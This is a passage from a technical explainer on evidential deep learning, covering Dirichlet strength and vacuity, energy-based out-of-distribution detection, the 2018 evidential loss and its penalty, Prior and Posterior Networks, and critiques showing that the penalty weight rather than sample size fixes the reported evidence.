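Adding 1 keeps vacuity between 0 and 1. Without it, K/S in the first row would be about 20, and Hayta and colleagues say that the ratio should not then be read as vacuity. Adding 1 also means that very low logits give a nearly flat density. Without it, concentration parameters of 0.05 would put nearly all the density in the corners of the simplex. This would represent near-certainty that one action is always right, with no indication of which one, like the coin that is either double-headed or double-tailed.

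Adding one to each action's evidence also changes the probabilities. In the third row, the mean probability of keeping the lane falls from 0.70 to 0.62 because the uncommitted mass is shared equally among the four actions.

### The energy score

Other researchers had already used the logits' common level to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) calls it an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits". Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, turned it into a detector that needs no retraining. In its basic form, their energy score is

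E = −ln [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

When α_k = exp(z_k), the sum in the brackets is the Dirichlet strength S, so ln S = −E. Lower energy therefore means a larger S.

In one example, a classifier trained on ten kinds of object gave a familiar image a top softmax probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. With each detector's threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the softmax rule wrongly accepted an average of 51 per cent of unfamiliar images across six collections, and the energy rule accepted 33 per cent. AUROC improved much less, from 90.9 to 91.9 per cent, and the energy score did worse than softmax on two of the six collections.

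The two energies in the example give S of about 72,000 for the familiar image and 1,200 for the house number. With ten classes and one added for each, vacuity is 0.0001 and 0.008. The house number correctly has the higher vacuity, but both values would indicate abundant evidence, so a good ranking is not enough. An energy detector needs a threshold fitted to data because ordinary training doesn't tie any particular energy to having no evidence.

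Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training controls S at all. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which don't change when every concentration parameter is multiplied by the same number. Malinin and Gales therefore call S degenerate under this loss, and *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, calls the resulting uncertainty estimates meaningless. Liu and colleagues argue instead that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, which means it raises S.

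The training step shows that both positions are partly right. For each example, cross-entropy pushes every logit in proportion to the difference between its label (one for the recorded action, zero for the rest) and its current probability. On the open road, this raises the logit for keep lane and lowers the others. If keep lane is already the most probable action, the sum of exponentials grows, as Liu and colleagues describe. At the four-way junction, each of the four recorded actions raises its own logit and lowers the others. Once the logits are equal, these pushes cancel out on average, whether the logits are all at −3 or all at 3, so the loss doesn't favour either level.

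So S is a by-product of ordinary training. It tends to rise where one answer is clearly right, but the loss does not determine it at an evenly split junction. An energy detector may therefore work well on images with clear labels but fail to distinguish a known tie from missing evidence. Some critics argue that evidential networks, too, are only anomaly detectors, even though their losses do train S.

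The level can also drift for reasons unrelated to the input. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes have systematically larger logits than others, and subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes NODE-SAFE, which restricts how much the sum and the size of the logits can vary during training.

Denœux reached a similar conclusion from Dempster-Shafer theory. For a choice between two options, he showed that an ordinary classifier's probability depends on the difference between the total weights of evidence for each, so weights of 0 and 0 give a probability of one half, as do weights of 5 and 5. The mass on "either option" does differ between these cases, at 1 for the first and 0.003 for the second. But many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, so choosing among them requires a further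 principle, such as preferring the setting that assumes the least evidence.

### A test on spoken commands

Hayta and colleagues tested how useful S is with and without training that targets it. They trained nine versions of a small network, five times each, to recognise 30 words in Google Speech Commands, a public collection of short recordings. The versions used the same architecture and data processing but differed in their losses and in how they computed concentration parameters.

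For every version, they ranked the test recordings by vacuity and separately by the entropy of the mean probabilities. If a network left out the 1 normally added to each class's evidence, they restored it before computing vacuity. They accepted as many recordings as possible while keeping 99.9 per cent of the accepted answers correct. The table gives the percentage of all test recordings that each network accepted and classified correctly. The "evidence penalty" is a term in the loss that discourages evidence for wrong answers.

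| Network | Accuracy with no stopping | Stopping by entropy | Stopping by vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 97.2 | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax with evidence penalty | 96.8 | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Evidential, no penalty | 96.7 | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Evidential with penalty | 96.9 | 81.6 | 81.6 |

For the ordinary softmax network, vacuity was a much worse guide than entropy, as we would expect if cross-entropy leaves S largely uncontrolled. An evidential output and loss did not fix this without the penalty. With the penalty, vacuity became useful even for the softmax network. This suggests that the penalty mattered more than the choice between a softmax and an evidential output. Results varied considerably between runs, especially for vacuity without the penalty, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

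The ordinary softmax network with entropy had the best average. In the evidential network with the penalty, vacuity and entropy gave almost identical results because, as Hayta and colleagues explain, the two measures accept largely the same recordings in such cases. Vacuity therefore added little for this task. They also chose the thresholds on the test recordings, so every figure is a somewhat optimistic estimate of performance on new data.

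Every test recording contained one of the 30 training words, so the experiment measured how well vacuity identifies mistakes on familiar inputs, which is closer to what entropy or dissonance is meant to measure. It did not include unknown words or other unfamiliar sounds, where vacuity is supposed to have an advantage.

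## How is a network trained to withhold evidence?

Engineers mostly train a network to withhold evidence indirectly. The usual training loss reduces evidence for wrong answers on the training examples, and engineers hope the network will also output little evidence for scenes unlike them. The loss doesn't cover the flooded underpass, because no recorded frame is labelled "zero evidence". Prior Networks supply that label by training on examples that engineers pick as unfamiliar. Posterior Networks don't need it because they compute evidence from how much training data lies near the input.

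### The 2018 loss

Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU to keep the evidence non-negative and considered three training losses. The first is the negative logarithm of the mean probability for the recorded action. The second averages cross-entropy over all the probability vectors that the Dirichlet describes, and the third averages squared error over the same vectors. Sensoy and colleagues chose squared error because the other two losses gave excessively high belief and less stable results.

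The averaged squared error splits into two terms. With y_k equal to one for the recorded action and zero for the others,

error = Σ (y_k − m_k)²

variance = Σ m_k(1 − m_k) / (S + 1)

The error term falls as the mean probabilities approach the label. The variance term falls as S grows, so it rewards evidence of any kind. Sensoy and colleagues proved that the error term is always the larger of the two for each option, so fitting the label takes priority. But a network can still fit the labels well with large amounts of evidence for every action, provided that the recorded one gets most of it. They therefore added a penalty:

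penalty = λ × KL[Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only when they match. α̃ is the list of concentration parameters with the recorded action's value reset to one. The penalty therefore ignores evidence for the recorded action and pulls evidence for all the others towards zero. Its weight λ is t/10 in epoch t (the t-th pass through the training data) until it reaches one at the tenth epoch, and then stays there.

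Suppose the driver braked in one training frame. The table gives the loss for several possible outputs, with the penalty at full weight.

| Evidence for keep lane, brake, left, right | Error | Variance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| 2, 7, 0, 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 6, 2, 0, 0 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 2.16 | 3.12 |
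| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the network already favours braking, and most of the loss comes from the small amount of evidence for keeping the lane. Removing that evidence lowers the loss much more than adding a unit of evidence for braking, which helps only a little. From the third row onwards, more evidence for braking always lowers the loss, however much there already is.

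In the fourth row, the network assigns the most evidence to the wrong action. Without the penalty, the loss for this output would be 0.96, slightly more than the 0.90 for no evidence. With the penalty, it is 3.12. If the network cannot learn to classify a frame correctly, it gets the lowest loss by giving that frame almost no evidence, as Sensoy and colleagues intended. The penalty has a ten-epoch warm-up because an untrained network gets most frames wrong, and a full penalty from the start could push the evidence for those frames to zero before the network had learned to classify them.

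In each recording of the evenly split junction, the loss penalises evidence for the three actions the driver did not take, even though all four are equally common. Averaged over the four labels, the full loss is lowest when each action has evidence of about 0.05, which gives a vacuity of 0.95. The network's output at the junction would then be almost the same as at the underpass, however many recordings of the junction the training data contained. A smaller penalty weight would allow more evidence.

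Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning*, raise a similar concern about ambiguous examples that carry a single label. They reweight the loss according to how informative each example's evidence is. The method showed consistent gains in their own tests, but averaged slightly below the original 2018 method in a later comparison on six sets of unfamiliar images.

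### The first experiments

Sensoy and colleagues tested their loss on LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.3 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 99.4 per cent for the same network with softmax. They also trained on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Accuracy was 83 per cent with their loss, 76 with softmax, 79 with an ensemble and 84 with dropout.

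They then gave the digit network images of letters and the photograph network images from the five classes they had left out. In both tests, the evidential network's probabilities were closer to equal than those of any other method they tested. They measured this by the entropy of the mean probabilities so that they could include methods that have no vacuity in the comparison.

But the comparison used only unfamiliar images, so a network that gave equal probabilities to every image would have come first. The method behaved somewhat like this when Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) re-ran it on all ten CIFAR-10 classes in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. Of the eight methods they tested, it came closest to equal probabilities on unfamiliar images, but its AUROC for separating unfamiliar from familiar images was only about 75 per cent. Its accuracy averaged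 75 per cent and varied widely between runs.

### The dead zone

The ReLU output creates a separate problem. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. ReLU turns every negative raw output into zero evidence, so a small change to a negative output doesn't affect the loss, and the gradient through that output is zero. If all four raw outputs are negative, the frame has zero evidence and contributes nothing to training, whatever its label.

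*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) proves this and shows that smoother output functions reduce the problem without removing it. Suppose the driver braked and all four raw outputs are −5. The gradient raising the braking output has size 0.75 with cross-entropy on a softmax output, about 0.005 with the log loss on a softplus or exponential output, and zero with ReLU. The penalty does not help, because it never raises evidence for the right answer and can move more examples into the dead zone.

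With a ReLU output, training can stall on the frames the network most needs to learn from. Engineers might collect labelled frames of flooded underpasses because the network outputs no evidence for them, but those frames would then have no direct effect on training. Their outputs could rise above zero only if updates from other frames happened to change the shared weights in the right way.

Pandey and Yu demonstrated the problem with four handwritten digits. A softmax network soon classified all four correctly. After 100 training steps, a ReLU evidential network with the squared-error loss and no penalty had still learned only two of them and gave the other two zero evidence.

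Pandey and Yu found the same problem at a larger scale on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. After 200 epochs with the log loss and a full-weight penalty, the ReLU network's average evidence was 0.01 or less on every training image. The same was true of 29,483 images with softplus and 48,318 with the exponential, which Pandey and Yu recommend because its gradients are stronger where evidence is low. For negative raw outputs, the exponential's slope is at most twice that of softplus.

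Their remedy is an extra term in the loss:

−u × ln(evidence for the right answer)

Training treats the vacuity u in this term as a constant. With an exponential output, the term pushes up the correct answer's raw output with a strength of exactly u, which is close to one when there is no evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Only 30 training images then stayed at or below 0.01.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) writes the term using the raw output and applies it only when that output is negative. The paper also proposes a new output function that is exponential for negative values and linear for positive ones, so that evidence does not explode. With a well-chosen penalty weight, the term added between 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on four image datasets. The gain was much larger with a heavy penalty. On CIFAR-100 with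 a penalty weight of one, accuracy was about 70 per cent with the term and 34 per cent without it.

In that test, the collapsed network scored better on calibration because it gave low confidence to almost everything and was usually wrong. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 1.6 points, compared with 26.4 for the repaired network.

The remedy helps the network learn but barely improves vacuity as a stop signal. In Pandey and Yu's test with house numbers as unfamiliar images, it raised vacuity's AUROC from 88.0 to 88.3 per cent. The top probability of an ordinary softmax network scored 86.7 per cent.

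They also found that squared error, the loss chosen in 2018, was the weakest of the three on CIFAR-100. With ReLU, accuracy was 31 per cent using squared error and 61 per cent using the log loss. Squared error cannot exceed two, so even a confident mistake has only a limited effect on training.

### Removing parts of the loss

Other researchers argue that much of the 2018 method is unnecessary. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* describes two simplified versions. R-EDL makes the prior weight W adjustable and drops the variance term. Re-EDL also drops the penalty, which leaves only the squared error of the mean probabilities.

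One objection to the variance term is that it reaches zero only with infinite evidence, so it keeps pushing the network towards overconfidence. Sensoy and colleagues meant the penalty to shrink evidence for images that the network could not classify, but critics object that it also removes evidence for wrong classes from images the network classifies correctly. For example, an image of a cat that looks like a dog should arguably produce some evidence for "dog".

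The table gives average results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The detection score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images. Like AUROC, it measures ranking and is 100 when perfect, but the score expected by chance depends on the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar images. The vacuity column is calculated from the average evidence on unfamiliar images.

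| Version | Evidence for right class, familiar images | Evidence for wrong classes, familiar images | Evidence on unfamiliar images | Vacuity at that evidence | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 loss | 283 | 1.7 | 29 | 0.26 | 82.3 |
| 2018 loss, no penalty | 1,123 | 49 | 471 | 0.02 | 84.5 |
| R-EDL | 70 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 0.46 | 83.7 |
| Re-EDL | 830 | 32 | 302 | 0.03 | 85.5 |

Dropping the penalty improved the ranking but raised evidence everywhere. Re-EDL had the best detection score of the four, yet it assigned evidence of 302 to a typical unfamiliar image, which is far too high to indicate missing evidence. A rule that stopped when vacuity exceeded 0.5 would almost never trigger. Vacuity would work only with a threshold fitted to data, as with the energy score.

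In the speech-command experiment, removing the penalty made vacuity much worse at identifying misclassified recordings. Those recordings were of familiar kinds, so the two results can both be right. Re-EDL also lost its advantage over R-EDL in most tests with only a few training examples per class, and R-EDL did better on images with added noise. At the highest noise level, it detected them with an AUPR of 93.5, compared with 89.8 for Re-EDL.

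### Training on unfamiliar examples

All these versions learn only from familiar examples. Prior Networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced, also learn from a second set of unfamiliar examples. The target is a sharp Dirichlet at the recorded answer's corner of the simplex for a familiar example, and the flat Dirichlet of the zero-evidence state for an unfamiliar one. The loss is the sum of the KL divergences between these targets and the network's outputs. Engineers have to choose how sharp to make the familiar target, and they move a little of its probability to the other answers because a perfectly sharp target is hard to train towards.

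Malinin and Gales wanted a third kind of output for known ties, with the density concentrated at the centre of the simplex, but the original loss does not produce it. At the evenly split junction, the four recorded actions set targets at four different corners, and a single Dirichlet has to fit them all. If the targets are (97, 1, 1, 1) and the three other orderings of those numbers, the best fit has parameters of about 0.23 each. S is then 0.9, lower than in the zero-evidence state, and the density is concentrated in the corners.

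This may explain why mutual information did worse than guessing on their noisy digits. Dirichlet parameters of 0.23 give a mutual information of 0.76 nats, compared with 0.30 for the flat Dirichlet, so an image tied between known classes would rank as less familiar than an unfamiliar image. Malinin and Gales later reversed the direction of the divergence to avoid such targets with several peaks.

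The method also depends on the choice of unfamiliar examples. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) notes that the standard solution is to use another real dataset, since nobody has samples of every input the network might receive. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) considers this hopeless, because the set of possible unfamiliar inputs is infinite. It also points out that nothing limits the evidence a Prior Network can assign outside both training sets. In its experiments, a Prior Network trained with random noise as the unfamiliar examples grew more confident as inputs moved away from the data.

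*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) compares published results for Prior Networks trained with noise in this way. At telling digits from Japanese characters, the original version had an AUPR of 93, close to the 96 of the 2018 evidential loss. At telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, it had 43, compared with 79, and it classified only 27 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Noise is a crude substitute for a real dataset, so the method would probably do better with better examples.

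Ulmer and colleagues also list methods that need no unfamiliar examples because they train the Dirichlet to imitate an ensemble, which has to be trained first.

### Evidence from density

Posterior Networks tie evidence to the location of the training data. A network first reduces each input to a short list of features. For each option, a second model then estimates how densely that option's training examples cover each part of the feature space. The evidence is

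e_k = N_k × density_k(features of the input)

where N_k is the number of training examples of option k. Suppose 2,000 training frames record a left turn. At a familiar junction where their density is 0.0125, the evidence for going left is 25. In the underpass, where the density might be one in a million, it is 0.002.

A probability density must add up to one over the whole space, so the total evidence for left turns is fixed at 2,000. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget. If the network assigns more evidence near the training data, it has less to assign elsewhere, whereas an ordinary evidential network has no such limit. The training loss is the averaged cross-entropy, with a small reward for spread-out Dirichlets.

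The result is a count per unit of feature space, though, so doubling every distance in a two-dimensional feature space would divide all the evidence values by four. The method also assumes that unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. If the features respond to lane markings but not to water, the underpass may have features similar to those of the motorway frames and receive plenty of evidence. The same feature overlap limits softmax, and the budget cannot prevent it.

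Yoon and Kim combine density with an evidential network that has already been trained. They argue that the 2018 method ignores distance, and illustrate this with a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The evidential network was uncertain along the boundary between the crescents but confident about points far from both. Their method, density-aware evidential learning, has three steps:

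1. After training, fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) density to each class in feature space.
2. For a new input, convert the logarithm of its density to a score s between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that it is no denser than the least typical training example, and 1 that it is at least as dense as the most typical.
3. Multiply every logit by s, then take exponentials to get the concentration parameters: α_k = exp(s × z_k).

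With the driving policy's logits of 2.64, 1.39, 0 and 0, the results are:

| s | Concentration parameters | S | Mean probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14, 4, 1, 1 | 20 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.7, 2, 1, 1 | 7.7 | 0.48, 0.26, 0.13, 0.13 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.25 each |

This is temperature scaling with a separate temperature of 1/s for each input, so it can lower the network's confidence in the underpass without lowering it elsewhere. It still cannot distinguish every tie from missing evidence, because if the logits at the junction are all zero, the concentration parameters are all one whatever the density.

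Yoon and Kim report 91.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.6 for the 2018 method. AUPR rose from 79.1 to 85.5 against house numbers and from 84.2 to 88.2 against CIFAR-100 photographs. Most of the accuracy gain came from dropping the "plus one" and using the exponential, while density mainly improved detection. They also prove that uncertainty grows with distance from the training inputs, but the proof covers only networks built from residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input, and their CIFAR-10 network had none.

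Carlotti and colleagues re-ran many of these methods and added their own, called DIP-EDL. It trains a classifier and a density model separately, then sets the evidence for each class to

number of training examples × density of the input × class probability

The table gives average percentages over four runs on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 photographs are similar to the training images, and house numbers are less so.

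| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 evidential loss | 75 | 76 | 75 |
| R-EDL | 90 | 85 | 87 |
| Re-EDL | 89 | 86 | 91 |
| Posterior Network | 82 | 77 | 78 |
| Density-aware evidential learning | 89 | 83 | 86 |
| DIP-EDL | 95 | 90 | 97 |
| Dropout | 95 | 88 | 88 |
| Ensemble | 96 | 91 | 96 |

Density-aware learning again beat the 2018 loss, but it did no better than R-EDL or Re-EDL on any of the three measures. DIP-EDL matched the ensemble, but part of its lead over the other evidential methods may come from a better classifier, since the accuracies differ so much.

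Carlotti and colleagues also removed one part of DIP-EDL at a time. Removing the classifier cut accuracy to 10 per cent, the level of guessing, but did not change detection of unfamiliar images. Without the density model, accuracy was unchanged but detection fell to chance, because every image then received the same total evidence. In this design, the ability to withhold evidence comes entirely from the density model.

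The density model needs enough data and informative features. Carlotti and colleagues also trained the methods to tell galaxy spectra from quasar spectra, with stars as the unfamiliar class. Galaxies were much rarer than quasars in the training data, and R-EDL, Re-EDL and density-aware learning all labelled nearly everything a quasar. DIP-EDL classified 89 per cent correctly, the same as the ensemble, but its AUROC for detecting stars was 68 per cent, compared with the ensemble's 74.

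## Does the reported evidence measure what the network does not know?

The reported evidence usually does not measure what the network does not know. On familiar inputs, the most common evidential losses push the Dirichlet strength S towards a value set by the penalty weight λ, which engineers choose in advance. That value is the same after a hundred training examples as after a million, so S does not count the relevant data. Vacuity can still be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which may be enough to detect them. Researchers have proposed several fixes, but the one with the clearest statistical meaning requires training many networks first.

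Suppose a network is trained on recorded tosses to take a photograph of a coin and output a Dirichlet for heads and tails. Counting gives S = 10,002 for the coin with 10,000 tosses and S = 2 for the coin with none. If the network's evidence measured knowledge, it would output values of S similar to these.

### What a single label reveals

A loss is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting exactly what they believe. Cross-entropy is proper for ordinary probabilities. Evidential training needs a loss with the same property for second-order distributions, so that a wide distribution gets the lowest loss when there is little relevant data.

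Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) that virtually no such loss exists. In the coin example, each training label is a single outcome, and the probability that the next toss lands heads is the mean of the second-order distribution, whatever its spread. That mean is one half for both coins, so any Dirichlet the network might output has the same expected loss for both. The loss therefore cannot favour a narrow Dirichlet for the first coin and a wide one for the second. Savage's pairs of tosses would distinguish the coins, but the usual losses score one label at a time.

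Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that this result is of limited use, because practical losses compare the network's Dirichlet with a target distribution, a form that Bengs and co-authors did not analyse. The objection holds when the target comes from a separate source, such as an ensemble. In ordinary evidential training, however, a fixed formula turns each label into the target, so the loss still depends only on the output and one label.

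An earlier paper by Bengs and co-authors, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (2022), set two requirements. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training data grows, and the second-order distribution should shrink to a single point as the data becomes infinite. They studied the loss used in Posterior Networks, in which λ is the weight of the reward for spread-out Dirichlets. They made three claims:

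- With λ at zero, the best output is a single point at every sample size, so there is no uncertainty left to fall.
- With a large λ, the distribution never shrinks to a point.
- With a small λ, uncertainty does not fall steadily with more data.

Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of the second and third claims. Both proofs take the entropy of a single point to be 0, but it is minus infinity. For four actions, the flat Dirichlet has the highest possible entropy, −ln 6, or about −1.79. An entropy of 0 would therefore make complete certainty look more spread out than complete ignorance. After the correction, the third claim no longer holds, but the second holds for every positive λ.

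### Comparison with retrained networks

To judge whether a second-order distribution is right, researchers need something to compare it with. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proposed a reference distribution, built in three steps:

1. Draw a new training set of N examples from the same source as the original.
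2. Train an ordinary network on it and record the network's prediction for the input in question.
3. Repeat many times and collect the predictions.

If the predictions hardly vary, N examples are enough to settle the answer for that architecture and training method. If they vary widely, the answer depends on which examples were in the training set. The reference also depends on the choice of network, loss and optimiser, so Jürgens and colleagues do not treat it as the true uncertainty. Nor can it reveal a mistake that all the retrained networks share. If they all confidently kept their lane in the flooded underpass, the reference would be narrow but centred on the wrong action.

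Their first two theorems concern losses without a penalty. One kind averages the probability vectors and then computes the loss of the mean. The other computes the loss for each vector and then averages the losses. The table gives both for a fair coin, using cross-entropy.

| Concentration parameters | S | Loss of the mean | Mean of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.6931 | 1.0000 |
| 51, 51 | 102 | 0.6931 | 0.6981 |
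| 5,001, 5,001 | 10,002 | 0.6931 | 0.6932 |

The first theorem covers the loss computed from the mean. Many Dirichlet parameter settings with different values of S have the same mean and therefore the same loss, so training does not favour one S over another. Softmax training likewise does not determine the common level of the logits.

The second theorem covers the mean of the losses. If the loss is convex, as cross-entropy and squared error are, any spread around the best probability vector raises the average loss. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore minimise the loss at every sample size by putting all its probability on a single vector, even though finite data should leave some uncertainty.

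The third theorem covers training with a penalty that pulls the output towards a fixed distribution, such as the flat Dirichlet. Jürgens and colleagues show that λ then sets an "uncertainty budget", the total uncertainty the network spreads over its training examples. If λ is small enough, this budget is too small to match the reference. The theorem proves only that, for any source of data, some λ and some input give a mismatch. It does not rule out that a well-chosen λ could match the reference in a particular case.

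Their simulation tested whether this matters in practice. Each input was a number between 0 and 0.5, and each label was a coin toss whose chance of heads varied smoothly with the input, from 0.5 to 0.9. They trained small networks on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and estimated the reference by resampling the training set 100 times. They then compared predictions for inputs from 0 to 1, so the upper half of the range had no training data.

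With the mean of the losses and no penalty, the network's 95 per cent bands were extremely narrow. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no data. Jürgens and colleagues measured the distance to the reference for six values of λ between 0 and 0.5. The distance stayed relatively large whether or not there was training data nearby, and changing λ made no clear difference.

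They then trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples with different random starting weights. With the mean of the losses and no penalty, the concentration parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the loss of the mean, the parameters differed greatly from one network to the next. A penalty slowed the growth in the first case and reduced the variation in the second, but the amount of evidence then depended on the penalty.

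### How λ fixes the amount of evidence

Shen and colleagues worked out exactly what a penalised loss trains the network to output. For an example with label y, the loss is

average of −ln p_y over the Dirichlet + λ × KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

Let η_k be the true probability of option k for a given input. The best output follows in four steps:

1. Averaged over the labels that occur with this input, the first term becomes the average of −Σ η_k ln p_k.
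2. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the network's density minus the logarithm of the flat density. Both terms of the loss are now averages over the same Dirichlet, so they combine into λ times the average of ln(network's density) − ln(flat density × p₁^(η₁/λ) × … × p_K^(η_K/λ)).
3. A Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the probabilities. The product inside the second logarithm is therefore, apart from a constant, a Dirichlet density with parameters 1 + η_k/λ.
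4. The whole loss is λ times the KL divergence from the network's Dirichlet to this one, plus a constant. It is lowest when the two match.

The best output is therefore

α_k = 1 + η_k / λ

S = K + 1/λ

u = K / (K + 1/λ)

With ten classes and λ = 0.01, S is 110 and vacuity is about 0.09 on every familiar input. Neither formula contains the number of training examples. The table shows how much the result depends on λ.

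| λ | S with ten classes | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.001 |

The sample size drops out because every example brings its own copy of the penalty. Ten thousand tosses contribute ten thousand labels and ten thousand penalties, so the balance between them is the same as for one toss. For a network flexible enough to learn each coin separately, λ = 0.01 gives the following:

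| Tosses of the coin | S by counting | S that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Not determined |
| 1 | 3 | 102 |
| 100 | 102 | 102 |
| 10,000 | 10,002 | 102 |

After a single toss that lands heads, the best output is (101, 1), which means a 99 per cent chance of heads with a lot of apparent evidence. Applying the penalty once per coin instead of once per toss, which means setting λ to one divided by the number of tosses, would restore the correct counts. But engineers would then need to know how many relevant examples each input has, which is what they wanted the network to work out.

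The formula assumes that the network is flexible enough and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. A real network shares its weights between inputs and usually stops short of the minimum, so it may handle a single toss better than the formula predicts. The formula covers Posterior Networks and a later version of Prior Networks, among others. Shen and colleagues showed that these methods use the same loss on familiar examples, despite their different motivations.

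The 2018 loss of Sensoy and colleagues fits less exactly. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the optimum is still a fixed distribution, but it has no simple formula. This loss also exempts evidence for the right answer from the penalty, whereas Shen and colleagues penalise that evidence too. The number of recordings still does not affect which outputs minimise the 2018 loss, because any loss that averages over examples depends on the proportion of examples with each label, not on their number.

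### Experiments on sample size and λ

Shen and colleagues trained four such methods, including Posterior Networks, on datasets of increasing size. They used mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty on held-out data. Accuracy rose with more data, but the uncertainty stayed almost constant and never approached zero. They found the same on artificial two-dimensional data.

The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although the randomness of the labels did not. At the evenly split junction, the formula for α gives an average entropy of 1.13 nats with λ = 1 and 1.37 nats with λ = 0.01. The drivers' choices have an entropy of 1.39 nats in both cases.

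In another experiment, they trained on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested detection of four kinds of unfamiliar images. Detection was always better with smaller λ. At the best value, 0.0001, the training target was about 10,000 units of evidence for every familiar image, regardless of how many similar images the network had trained on.

Shen and colleagues also replaced the evidential loss with a much cruder one. It used squared error to push the logarithm of each concentration parameter towards a large constant for the labelled class and towards zero for the others. Detection was about as good as before. They conclude that these networks are anomaly detectors, closely related to the energy score, and that the theory of second-order distributions adds little to their performance.

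A detector needs S to be low on unfamiliar inputs, but the loss for familiar examples does not ensure this. On the two-dimensional data, a method with neither a density model nor unfamiliar training examples could not separate regions with data from regions without. Methods that added one of these had other problems. The performance of Prior Networks depended on whether the architecture included batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's outputs. In a Posterior Network with two features, the density model correctly gave low evidence far from the training features, but unfamiliar images had features in the same region as familiar ones.

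### The same problem in regression

Evidential regression applies the idea to numbers, such as a steering angle. The best-known version, which Amini and co-authors introduced in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2020), outputs four parameters, usually written γ, ν, α and β. They describe a distribution over the mean and variance of the answer:

predicted value = γ

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / [(α − 1)ν]

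The main part of the loss depends only on the predicted distribution of the angle, after averaging over the unknown mean and variance, and different parameters can give the same distribution. With α = 2, for example, ν = 1 and β = 0.5 give the same distribution as ν = 99 and β = 0.99, but the aleatoric and epistemic variances are 0.5 each in the first case and 0.99 and 0.01 in the second. This part of the loss therefore cannot distinguish a network that reports half of its variance as epistemic from one that reports only 1% as epistemic. Jürgens and colleagues' first theorem concerns the same problem.

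Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin examined the full loss, including its penalty, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2023). According to Shen and colleagues, they showed that the loss's optimum is a degenerate distribution, which suggests that the method works in practice because of how training proceeds, not because of the loss itself. If so, training for longer or with a different optimiser could change the reported uncertainty even if the data stayed the same.

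Meinert and co-authors nevertheless defended the method as a useful heuristic whose output is a reasonable stand-in for epistemic uncertainty. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, take the same view. Their model estimates how relevant each search result is and how likely users are to look at each position on the page, with a second-order distribution for both. They prove that their training objective also favours distributions that collapse to a single point, but in their experiments the model still captured uncertainty about data it had not trained on.

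### Ranking

The critics accept part of this defence. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that they receive higher uncertainty than familiar ones. They suggest that evidential scores may estimate how much training data lies nearby in feature space, though they say this needs more research. Shen and colleagues also accept that evidential networks can detect anomalies efficiently.

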